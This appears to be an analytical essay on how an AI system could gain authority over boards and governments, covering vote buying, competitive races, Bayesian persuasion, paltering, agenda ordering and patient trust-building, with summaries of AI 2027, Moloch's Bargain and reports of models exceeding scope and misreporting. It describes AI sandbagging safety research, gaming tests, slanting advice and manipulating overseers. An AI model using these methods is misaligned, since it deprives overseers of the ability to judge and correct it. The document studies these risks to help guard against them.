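Now suppose she publicly offers the same sum to all three. Each member compares the bribe with his loss multiplied by the chance that his vote is pivotal. If everyone whose loss is below some cutoff *v* accepts, the chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member at the cutoff therefore has an expected loss of 2*v*²(1 − *v*) from voting yes. This peaks at 8/27, or about 0.30, when *v* is 2/3. If the bribe is any larger, members just above any cutoff would also rather accept, so the cutoff rises until everyone says yes. Three bribes of 8/27 add up to 8/9, less than half the cost of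 bribing two members. The briber does not need the third vote, but paying for it makes the other two members doubt that they could stop the proposal.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan is generally to bribe at least about 50% more members than the number of votes required, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. If the committee and the number of votes required both double, the cost less than doubles. Newman makes a similar point in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* about blockchains whose security depends on many independent miners. A small miner barely affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, so spreading power widely can make a majority cheaper to bribe.

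The briber gets this discount only if she makes her offers publicly, as Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) showed in an earlier version of their paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*. If she makes them privately, each member suspects that she is paying only as many people as she needs, which would make his own vote pivotal, so he holds out for the full price. Their example of the public approach is Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who tampered with a jury in 1962. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered one of them no more than help with a promotion, and kept going after another had reported him. The parallel is loose because a single juror can block a conviction. Hoffa eventually went to prison for the tampering.

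### Influence without a bribe

A company may be able to win a committee's vote without promising anything. Dahm, Dur and Glazer (2012), in *How a firm can induce legislators to adopt a bad policy*, describe a firm that wants a protective tariff and is also looking for somewhere to build a factory. It hints that it would rather build where it has support. Suppose there are nine districts, the tariff would cost each of them 100, and the factory would be worth 90 to whichever district got it. If the other eight legislators vote for the tariff, the ninth cannot stop it. Her district has a one-in-nine chance of getting the factory if she votes yes, worth 10 on average, and no chance if she votes no. So all nine vote yes, and together the districts lose 900 to gain a factory worth 90.

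Nine no votes would not be stable here, because any legislator could switch to yes and win the factory outright. The hint is also believable without a contract, since a firm has good business reasons to prefer a district that wants it. Dahm and colleagues quote Lawrence O'Brien, an aide to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, on how the National Football League dealt with Congress. The league put off deciding where to place new teams while a dozen or so states were hoping for one, and it used their hopes to its advantage when legislation came up.

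The result is less robust than Dal Bó's. The tariff also fails if exactly four legislators vote for it and five hold out, because none of the five wants to be the one who lets it through. It fails if the legislators vote one after another and cannot change their votes, because the early voters can safely support the tariff until it is one vote short, and nobody will then cast the deciding vote. Dal Bó's pivotal offers still work when members vote in turn, and voting in turn makes large committees cheaper for Louis-Sidois and Musolff's briber to buy.

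These models might explain why lobbying looks so cheap. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. But the data don't show that anyone bought votes with pivotal promises, and spending may be low because it buys little. Dahm and colleagues cite a review of nearly 40 studies in which campaign contributions mostly had no clear effect on how legislators voted.

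### What rival bidders do to the price

Competition should make votes more expensive, and Dal Bó agrees that free capture disappears once a second briber competes. He adds that free capture can survive if entering costs even a little, presumably because a newcomer would expect a bidding war and no profit from it.

Even a bidding war may not benefit the voters. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) compares two ways for rival parties to compete. In one example, two of three voters prefer party X, but winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to its rival, Y. If the parties buy votes outright, in steps of 1, Y wins by offering 1 per vote. X does not bid because it knows that Y would outbid it, and it would have to pay for any votes it had bought even if it lost. If the parties can only make promises that the winner must honour, X can compete without that risk, and it wins by promising 2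 to the middle voter, who already leaned its way. Rivalry therefore raises the price when only the winner pays, but when losers must pay too, the side with the most to gain tends to win for very little, whatever the voters want.

Laboratory experiments support one part of this theory. When two lobbies bid in turn, the first can protect itself by buying more votes than it needs, because its rival must then win back more of them. *Buying supermajorities in the lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2021) found that people playing the lobbies did this. The 2018 version of the paper reported that the theory predicted behaviour much less well when both lobbies bid at the same time.

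### Could a superintelligent system do this?

A superintelligent system would meet some of these conditions better than a human briber. Dal Bó expected complicated offers to cause argument and delay in practice, but a system that knew each director well could explain the offer in a way that suited her and adjust it when a colleague wavered. It could keep track of a legislature of 400 as easily as a board of seven. If it also took the minutes or ran the voting software, it would see every vote. If it managed a fortune, people might believe its very large promises. But it would need the power to spend that money without a human signature, which is what the shipping company's board was voting on.

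Trust would be a bigger obstacle. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps her word, as a corporation might if it deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for paying. A new AI system has no such reputation, and its owners might replace it before it paid. Courts do not enforce bribes. Even if the promise were legal, a director could not sue the system itself, because it is not a legal person. She would have even less power over it once the vote had given it more authority. Buterin mentions two substitutes for trust: a third party who holds the money, or a blockchain program that pays out automatically. Both need a reliable record of the votes and could leave evidence for investigators.

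The briber also has to approach more people than she needs, and any of them could report her. The lost wallets and the Czech sorting task suggested that many people turn down money when taking it is plainly wrong. A system that offered five directors cash for pivotal votes would run a serious risk of one of them calling a lawyer.

Hints about investment avoid most of these difficulties. The shipping company's system could truthfully tell the board that new warehouses do best where the local director is keen to work with the system. If at least five of the seven directors wanted a warehouse in their region, each would have a reason to vote for the extra authority even if they all thought it unwise, and none would have received an offer she had to declare.

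## How could profit make a company or government dependent on an AI system?

An AI system could gain authority without bribing anyone. If it does its work well, each new power a company grants it brings in more money, and a company that withholds those powers may lose customers to a rival that grants them. A board may then vote to give the system more power even though every director regrets it.

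### Two companies and a race

Suppose the shipping company has one rival, and each must decide whether to let its AI system sign contracts without a human signature. If neither does, each will earn $100 million over the next five years. If only one does, its system closes deals faster and takes $30 million of business from the other company. Handing over control costs a company $20 million in expected losses, because some bad contracts will get through and it will be harder to change course later. If both hand over control, neither takes business from the other, and each still bears the $20 million in expected losses.

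| Profits in $ millions (company / rival) | Rival keeps control | Rival hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps control | 100 / 100 | 70 / 110 |
| Company hands over control | 110 / 70 | 80 / 80 |

Whatever its rival does, the company earns $10 million more by handing over control to the AI system. The same is true for the rival, so both hand over control and earn $80 million each, although each would earn $100 million if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The secret ballots and unanimity rules that make a committee expensive to bribe would not prevent it, because even honest, well-informed directors would vote to hand over control.

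The companies face the same choice whenever the systems could take on something new. After three rounds with these figures, each company would earn only $40 million. The race should stop at any step with an expected loss of, say, $50 million, because that exceeds the $30 million of business at stake. But if $35 million of the loss fell on customers and the public, each board would count only the remaining $15 million, and the race could continue without any deception. If the companies bore the whole loss themselves, a system would have to mislead the directors about the size of the loss to get their votes.

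These figures are invented, but in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect real companies to face this kind of pressure and predict that firms with strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and the copies need no sleep, minimum wage or social security contributions. They also expect firms to stop training people for work they plan to automate, which makes automation hard to reverse. If the two shipping companies later agreed to bring back human signatures, each would regain $20 million, but neither would do so if hiring and training new staff cost it $25 million.

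The prediction is weakest where mistakes are expensive. A bank that supervised its system closely might do better than one that didn't, and then competition would favour oversight.

### Dependence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and governments give people what they want tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, most of that money would go elsewhere by default, and people would lose much of their power as consumers along with their wages.

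Governments could also come to need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. These governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might be in a similar position, especially if machines had replaced the soldiers and police officers who can now refuse an order. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AI systems which ones to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant.

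Norway is a partial counterexample to the oil comparison, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Evidently, a government can have reasons to stay responsive to its citizens besides depending on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one can simply move the problem. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state instead of employers, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of their wealth on lobbying.

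This drift toward dependence could happen even if nobody lies and every AI system follows its instructions faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues state that it requires no deliberate power grab by AI. They point to pressures that already exist. AI companies have reason to resist regulation that would reduce their future profits, and states compete over AI research for economic and strategic advantage. However, they do not measure how strong these pressures are, so their argument makes the drift plausible without showing how fast or how far it would go.

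### A race that includes a plotting system

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario, offered as a forecast, that combines a race with an AI system that has its own aims. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. It also tried to train the model to be honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it had no way in training to distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain.

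The company's safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover, though the probes are prone to false alarms. Agent-4 already runs much of the company's daily business and its cybersecurity. After someone leaks the researchers' memo, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others object that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with extra safety training and monitoring.

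Agent-4 needs very little manipulation to win this vote. People argue both sides of the case, and Agent-4 contributes mainly by having behaved well whenever it recognised a test, which kept the evidence inconclusive. The voters then decide in its favour because they fear losing the race.

Its successor, Agent-5, is much more active. It learns from the company's messages and emails what would alarm or reassure the committee, then makes sure only reassuring evidence appears. It also advises senior officials and members of Congress, slants its advice, and arranges favours between them. For these users, losing Agent-5 would feel like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. When China offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning. By mid-2028 people still formally approve the important decisions, but they nearly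 always accept what Agent-5 recommends.

Kokotajlo and colleagues left out superpersuasion because they were unsure whether even a superintelligent system could talk a typical person into anything. They think the story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That seems right for the early votes, when the committee already wanted to continue. The later events depend more on technical advantages. Agent-5 designed much of the system that monitors it, and Agent-4, which does some of the monitoring, is on its side.

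The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is still a story, and by its own account it becomes substantially more uncertain for events after 2026. In a second ending, which starts from the same committee meeting, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

If Agent-4 in *AI 2027* had no hidden aims, OpenBrain would still be in a hurry and officials would still come to rely on its products, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. But there would be no sabotaged research, no slanted advice and no successor secretly loyal to Agent-4. A perfect lie detector for AI systems would therefore prevent most of the harm in *AI 2027*, but it would do almost nothing to prevent the slow loss of human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

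### When misleading people sells

A system can also become deceptive without hidden aims, because its developers reward whatever wins customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

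OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 characters who read two versions of each message, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the winning versions and, in one variant, to predict the characters' comments as well. They instructed the models to stay truthful, and afterwards used GPT-4o to compare each message with its source and look for harmful content.

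The trained models won between 50% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions, where 50% means no improvement. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, before and after the models were trained with the characters' comments.

| Type of content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
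| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

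The headline figures overstate the effect. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, but this is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, and Llama's posts became more accurate. Their abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen. Greater dishonesty didn't always accompany greater success, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better.

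El and Zou ran one test with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The training therefore made the descriptions more appealing to people, but the test did not show that dishonesty was the reason.

Nobody instructed these models to deceive, and nothing suggests that they were following a plan. They are also weak by present standards. But the same thing could happen with an AI adviser. If a vendor keeps whichever version its clients rate most highly, the vendor and clients may unintentionally select one that tells boards what they like to hear.

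### From useful adviser to entrenched authority

The shipping company could become dependent on its system through a series of reasonable decisions.

| What the system does | What the company gains | What directors can no longer check | What could halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand alongside human forecasters | Fuller ships | Very little, since events soon prove a forecast right or wrong | Ignoring the forecasts, which costs little |
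| Drafts contracts and the board's briefing papers | Fewer hours of staff time | What the drafts leave out | A second paper from someone who does not use the system |
| Makes small deals without a signature | Speed | Individual deals, because people see only the totals | Spending limits and random audits |
| Signs all contracts and moves money | The rival's customers | Whether people would have done better, because the human planners have left | Keeping enough planners to run part of the fleet, or a rule for the whole industry |
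| Runs scheduling and security, monitors itself and recommends its own replacement | Continued operation | The monitoring | An outside authority that can shut it down, and a rehearsed way of working without it |

Granting an AI system small permissions can make people more willing to grant larger ones. *AI 2027* predicts that people will at first be reluctant to let AI agents buy things without oversight, but that small automatic purchases will become normal as the agents prove reliable. Reliability is a good reason to let a system continue with the same work, but it is weaker evidence that the system can be trusted with more authority. A system with hidden aims would also work reliably while it waited to be given more.

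Profit alone could be enough to take the company through all five rows of the table, without any manipulation. A system that did manipulate the directors would gain most by writing their briefing papers, because they rely on those papers to judge every later request. It could mislead them by choosing which true facts to include. Once the planners have left, the system would have less need to manipulate anyone. The ships would stay in port without it, so the directors may keep it running even if they have come to distrust it.

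A tax office could become dependent in the same way. An AI system might first select returns for officials to examine, then settle simple cases, and later difficult ones. Revenue rises each year, while the officials who could assess a complicated return by hand retire and are not replaced. A minister who wanted to remove the system would have to explain the lost revenue to colleagues who had already budgeted for it.

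### When companies hold back

Companies sometimes give up profit for safety. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one about staying within its permitted scope and the other about reporting what it had done.

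The decision was commercially costly. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to models from its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, also describes a two-week pause in training its latest models earlier that year and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company paused training again in late September, after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites.

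Several things probably made this restraint possible. OpenAI had tests that a model could fail before release, and someone with the authority to act on the results. However, a model that concealed its deceptions well enough would have passed. Politicians were also paying attention. According to TechSpot, OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that would not slow down, though the timing doesn't prove that his threat caused it. Jackson adds that investors were reacting badly to safety worries, so releasing the model might also have been expensive.

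Delaying GPT-6.1 may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed. The company kept the same underlying model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had already stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. A company with more customers than it can serve loses less by delaying a product. Nobody depended on GPT-6.1 yet. Jackson notes that on the day OpenAI shelved it, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Withdrawing that model would have disrupted every business that used it.

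In the shipping example, these conditions would either raise the expected loss from going ahead or reduce the business at stake. The OpenAI case is therefore good evidence that companies do not always give in to competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that one company can keep holding back while others advance. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

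A shared rule would remove much of the pressure. A fine of slightly more than $10 million for unsupervised signing would make both shipping companies keep control, and both would be better off because neither would ever pay it. OpenAI has asked for similar shared rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it shelved GPT-6.1, recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced training runs continues. OpenAI also supports compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports OpenAI's argument that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal does not set the exact threshold at which labs would have to prove their safeguards adequate. Siddiqui expected rivals to have difficulty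 agreeing on a voluntary pause.

Governments face the same problem with each other. That September, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping, China's leader, to share information about the dangers of AI. Condon reports that Trump also told reporters the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead. States have shown restraint in other areas. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so staying out meant losing customers, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Scientists can also detect these chemicals in the air, whereas outsiders cannot easily see how much authority a company or ministry has given its AI system.

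## How can true statements mislead a careful person?

A director who distrusts her company's AI system can check every figure in its briefing paper. Even if they are all correct, the system may steer her toward a particular decision by choosing what to measure and what to include. Knowing this may not help her much. Economists have worked out how far an adviser can sway someone who reasons perfectly, knows the adviser's aims and is never told a lie.

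### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as freeing a guilty one, so she convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

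Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If he finds out the truth about everyone, she convicts 30. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that reveals only part of the truth. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as sorting defendants into two bins, "convict" and "acquit". He starts with the 30 guilty defendants in the "convict" bin. If he adds 10 innocent people, the chance of guilt in that bin drops to 30 in 40, or 75%, and the judge still convicts everyone in it. He can keep adding innocent people until the bin holds 30 of them, when the chance of guilt is exactly 50%. The judge then convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of the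 100 are guilty.

An investigation that sorts people this way gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones (30 out of 70). Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of guilt after that result:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The same steps work for other values of the prior chance of guilt, *p*, and the judge's threshold, *t*. If an innocent person has a chance *x* of getting a "guilty" result, the judge convicts only if *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*) is at least *t*. The denominator is the share of all defendants with a "guilty" result, which is also the conviction rate, so the conviction rate can be at most *p*/*t*. In this example, that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

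No other design can beat this limit, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to *p*, her belief before it. If she convicts a share *q* of defendants and is at least *t* sure of each one's guilt, her average belief is at least *q* × *t*, so *q* × *t* cannot exceed *p*. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating would gain the prosecutor more. Even a superintelligent prosecutor could not get more than 60% of defendants convicted by communication alone, provided the judge reasons perfectly and knows how he produced the evidence.

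The investigation doesn't help the judge decide more cases correctly. Without it, she acquits all 100 defendants and is right about 70 of them. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is again 70. She makes 30 mistakes either way, but with the investigation she imprisons 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. Nobody has deceived her, since she knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, but she never gets the information she would need to tell which half.

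### A safety board in the judge's place

Suppose a safety board reviews AI systems before companies let them move money on their own. The board expects 30% of systems to be safe. Each system designs its own test and reports the result honestly. Safe systems always pass. Unsafe ones go wrong only on long tasks, so a longer test catches more of them. The table shows what happens to 300 systems, 90 of them safe, when each test is just long enough to satisfy the board.

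| How sure the board must be that a system is safe | Unsafe systems approved | Total approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 180 | 60% |
| 75% | 30 | 120 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 33% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% cuts approvals to 100 of the 300 systems, and the approvals it removes are all of unsafe systems. The board may still be no better off than with no tests. A 90% threshold makes sense for a board that considers a wrong approval nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. Without tests, that board would refuse all 300 systems, including 90 safe ones. With them, it approves 10 unsafe systems, which it considers as bad as refusing 90 safe ones.

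A board gains by demanding more certainty than it needs. Suppose it considers both mistakes equally bad but commits itself to a 90% threshold. It then makes 10 mistakes instead of 90, because the systems have to offer longer tests to get any approvals. But the board must keep to its rule even when a system turns out to be 80% likely to be safe and approving it would look sensible. The rule also fails if no available test can give 90% certainty.

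Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing two parties' preferences closer together can reduce the information that passes between them. In the table, for example, a board with a 50% threshold is closer to the systems' preference for approval than one with a 90% threshold, and it gets a less revealing test. They also describe a pattern that a suspicious board could look for, in which the rejections are beyond doubt but the approvals only just meet the threshold.

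The model assumes that the adviser cannot hide or alter a result once it exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is often roughly true. Medical journals, for example, require researchers to register a trial before they enrol any patients. Tobacco companies can limit the precision of the health studies they commission from outsiders, but may find it hard to suppress the findings afterwards. *Competition in Persuasion*, by Wu and Ye, found strong support for the model in the laboratory. People playing the prosecutor chose noisy tests, and people playing the judge followed the recommendations. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post about persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli doubts that anyone could list all the possible states of the world in most real cases. That is a bigger problem for open-ended advice than for deciding whether one system is safe.

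A real board would probably be easier to mislead than the judge. The board may not know which tests the system considered and rejected. If it took every pass as proof of safety, a test that nothing could fail would get all 300 systems approved. The formula gives the most that selection can achieve against a perfect reasoner, and that limit doesn't apply to people who misjudge the evidence.

### True answers that create false beliefs

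*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) examines paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Its opening example is Bill Clinton's 1998 statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true.

In one experiment, 80 students played landowners and each negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. Students earned more real money if they sold at a higher price. The buyers all planned commercial development, and the instructions prompted the students to ask about it. Some buyers admitted it, some falsely said they were planning housing, and some paltered, giving true but misleading answers such as "We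 have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Trust in the buyer, 1–7 | Change in trust after learning the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| A palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.1 | −1.9 |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.8 | −2.2 |

Paltering worked about as well as lying. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a modest difference between the two, but the results for both were far from those for telling the truth. Before sellers learned the buyer's plan, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, so their trust didn't help them detect the deception, and paltering was risky for the buyer only if the truth came out.

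People also find it easier to palter, or mislead with true statements, than to lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start, with a real $1 bonus for making the sale. When the misleading option was an outright lie, 55% chose it over the truth, compared with 71% when it was a true remark about how well the car had started the week before, even though the true remark gave them a smaller chance of selling. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% admitted paltering in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% admitted lying.

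One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On the website Many Co-Authors, three of her four co-authors on *Artful Paltering* said she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. So the land and car experiments are probably sound, but the survey figures deserve more caution.

An AI system may have no conscience to stop it from lying, but if people check its claims, it still has a reason to prefer true statements. A slanted briefing can pass an audit, and the system can say that it left out other facts for length.

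Systems don't automatically learn to mislead this subtly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed set of evidence, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the models moved a simulated juror towards conviction. With a juror who started 10% convinced, the smaller model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points during training. The models also went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six, and distorted the real evidence more often.

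These inventions became more obvious as training went on. Later versions of the models were also worse at recognising inventions when asked, so some of the false claims may have been errors rather than deliberate lies. The reward did not penalise false claims, and the models ended up with crude methods. Wei and colleagues got better results by combining instructions about acceptable strategies, honest examples and penalties for misconduct. A penalty that covered only false statements would not discourage paltering, and might even encourage it.

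The sellers in the land experiment had asked the right question, but they accepted an answer about the buyer's past. If they had insisted on a yes or no, he would have had to tell the truth or a lie that they could later hold against him. A misleading statement is harder to spot when nobody has asked a question, as with most of what a board reads in a briefing paper.

### Choosing the order of the votes

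A system that drafts a board's agenda can influence the result without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose three directors must choose between requiring a human signature on every contract ("keep"), letting the AI system sign small contracts ("small") and letting it sign everything ("full"). Amara is cautious and prefers as little automation as possible. Bruno wants some automation but would rather have too much than none. Celia wants full automation and thinks a mixed arrangement would be worse than either extreme.

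| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | keep | small | full |
| Bruno | small | full | keep |
| Celia | full | keep | small |

If the directors vote on two options at a time, "keep" beats "small" because Amara and Celia prefer it. "Small" beats "full" because Amara and Bruno prefer it. But "full" beats "keep" because Bruno and Celia prefer it. The majority preferences form a circle, so whatever the board chooses, two of the three directors would have preferred another option.

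The order of the votes therefore decides the outcome. If the board first votes between "keep" and "small", "keep" wins and then loses to "full". If it first votes between "small" and "full", "small" wins and then loses to "keep". To get full authority, a system only has to propose the first order, which looks natural because the board decides whether to relax the present rules a little, then compares the winner with the bolder plan.

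Looking ahead doesn't protect the directors if the system can predict that they will do it. If Amara saw that "keep" would lose to "full" in the final vote, she could vote for "small" at the start. With Bruno's vote, "small" would then win both rounds. But a system that expected the directors to look ahead could put "small" against "full" first instead. Bruno would see that "small" would then lose to "keep", his worst option, so he would vote for "full" straight away, and "full" would win both rounds.

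This trick works only if there is a circle, and circles are probably uncommon on small boards. If each director's ranking were random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce one, or about 6%. If Celia ranked "small" above "keep", there would be no circle, and "small" would win in either order. The system could still get full authority by leaving "small" off the agenda, since "full" would beat "keep" by two votes to one. Leaving out a popular compromise is simpler than arranging the votes, and it works more often. Directors can protect themselves by adding their own options and voting on every pair, which would reveal any circle.

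### Being right about small things

The prosecutor's method works partly because he is honest about some defendants. If he never cleared anyone, the judge would learn nothing from a "guilty" result. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), which replays the game with language models, describes a prosecutor who openly presents the evidence in favour of a clearly innocent defendant. The judge then finds him more believable when he asks for a conviction.

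An AI adviser could build up trust in the same way by being right about fuel prices and port delays for years before the board asks whether to give it more authority. Suppose the safety board starts out 30% sure that a system is safe, and then reads 20 accurate reports from it on minor matters. If the board thinks an unsafe system would have slipped up in 10% of its reports, it expects such a system to produce 20 clean ones only about 12% of the time. Bayes' rule raises its confidence in the system to 78%:

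0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.78

This calculation is correct if the 10% is correct. But an unsafe system that is waiting for more authority would report just as carefully as a safe one, so the 20 reports provide no evidence and the board should still be 30% sure.

The mistake becomes serious when the system also designs its own test. A board that is 78% confident needs much less evidence to reach its 90% threshold, so a shorter test is enough to convince it. If all 300 systems had clean records, the board would approve about 82 unsafe systems instead of 10. Every report and test result would be accurate, but the board would believe that 90% of the systems it approved were safe when the true figure was about 52%.

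The board's assumption is reasonable for human advisers, because careless people tend to be careless about small things as well as large ones, and few human fraudsters can keep up perfect work for years. It fails for an adviser that can be patient with almost no effort, whether it planned to be or only learned in training that early honesty is rewarded. A record of good work is much better evidence if the system had something to gain from cheating and had reason to think nobody would notice.

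### Treating silence as bad news

A classic reply to selective advice is to assume the worst about anything missing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied it to a salesman who may withhold facts but cannot misreport them. For example, suppose every AI system has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and may either show the board its score or withhold it.

If the board took silence to mean an average score of 3, systems with a 4 or 5 would disclose their scores. The silent ones would then have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would do better to disclose too. That would leave the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s would also disclose. Only systems with a 1 have no reason to, so the board can read silence as a 1. The adviser's self-interest therefore lets the board learn every score, as long as it is suspicious enough of silence.

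People are often not suspicious enough about what they are not told. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the participants who relied on these disclosures were too trusting when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. A board that makes a single decision to approve a powerful system gets no such feedback.

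Even a suspicious board needs to know that something is missing. Milgrom's buyer can check statements like "I have reported everything I know", which requires knowing what the seller knows. If the seller might not know the answer, silence has an innocent explanation. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that some information then always stays hidden. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and tests are inconclusive for a fifth of safe and unsafe systems alike. Out of 100 systems, 40 can prove that they are safe. The other 60 stay silent, and 10 of them are safe, so silence no longer proves that a system is unsafe. People would expect a superintelligent system to know the answer, so this excuse should be less convincing from one, but the board still has to think of the question.

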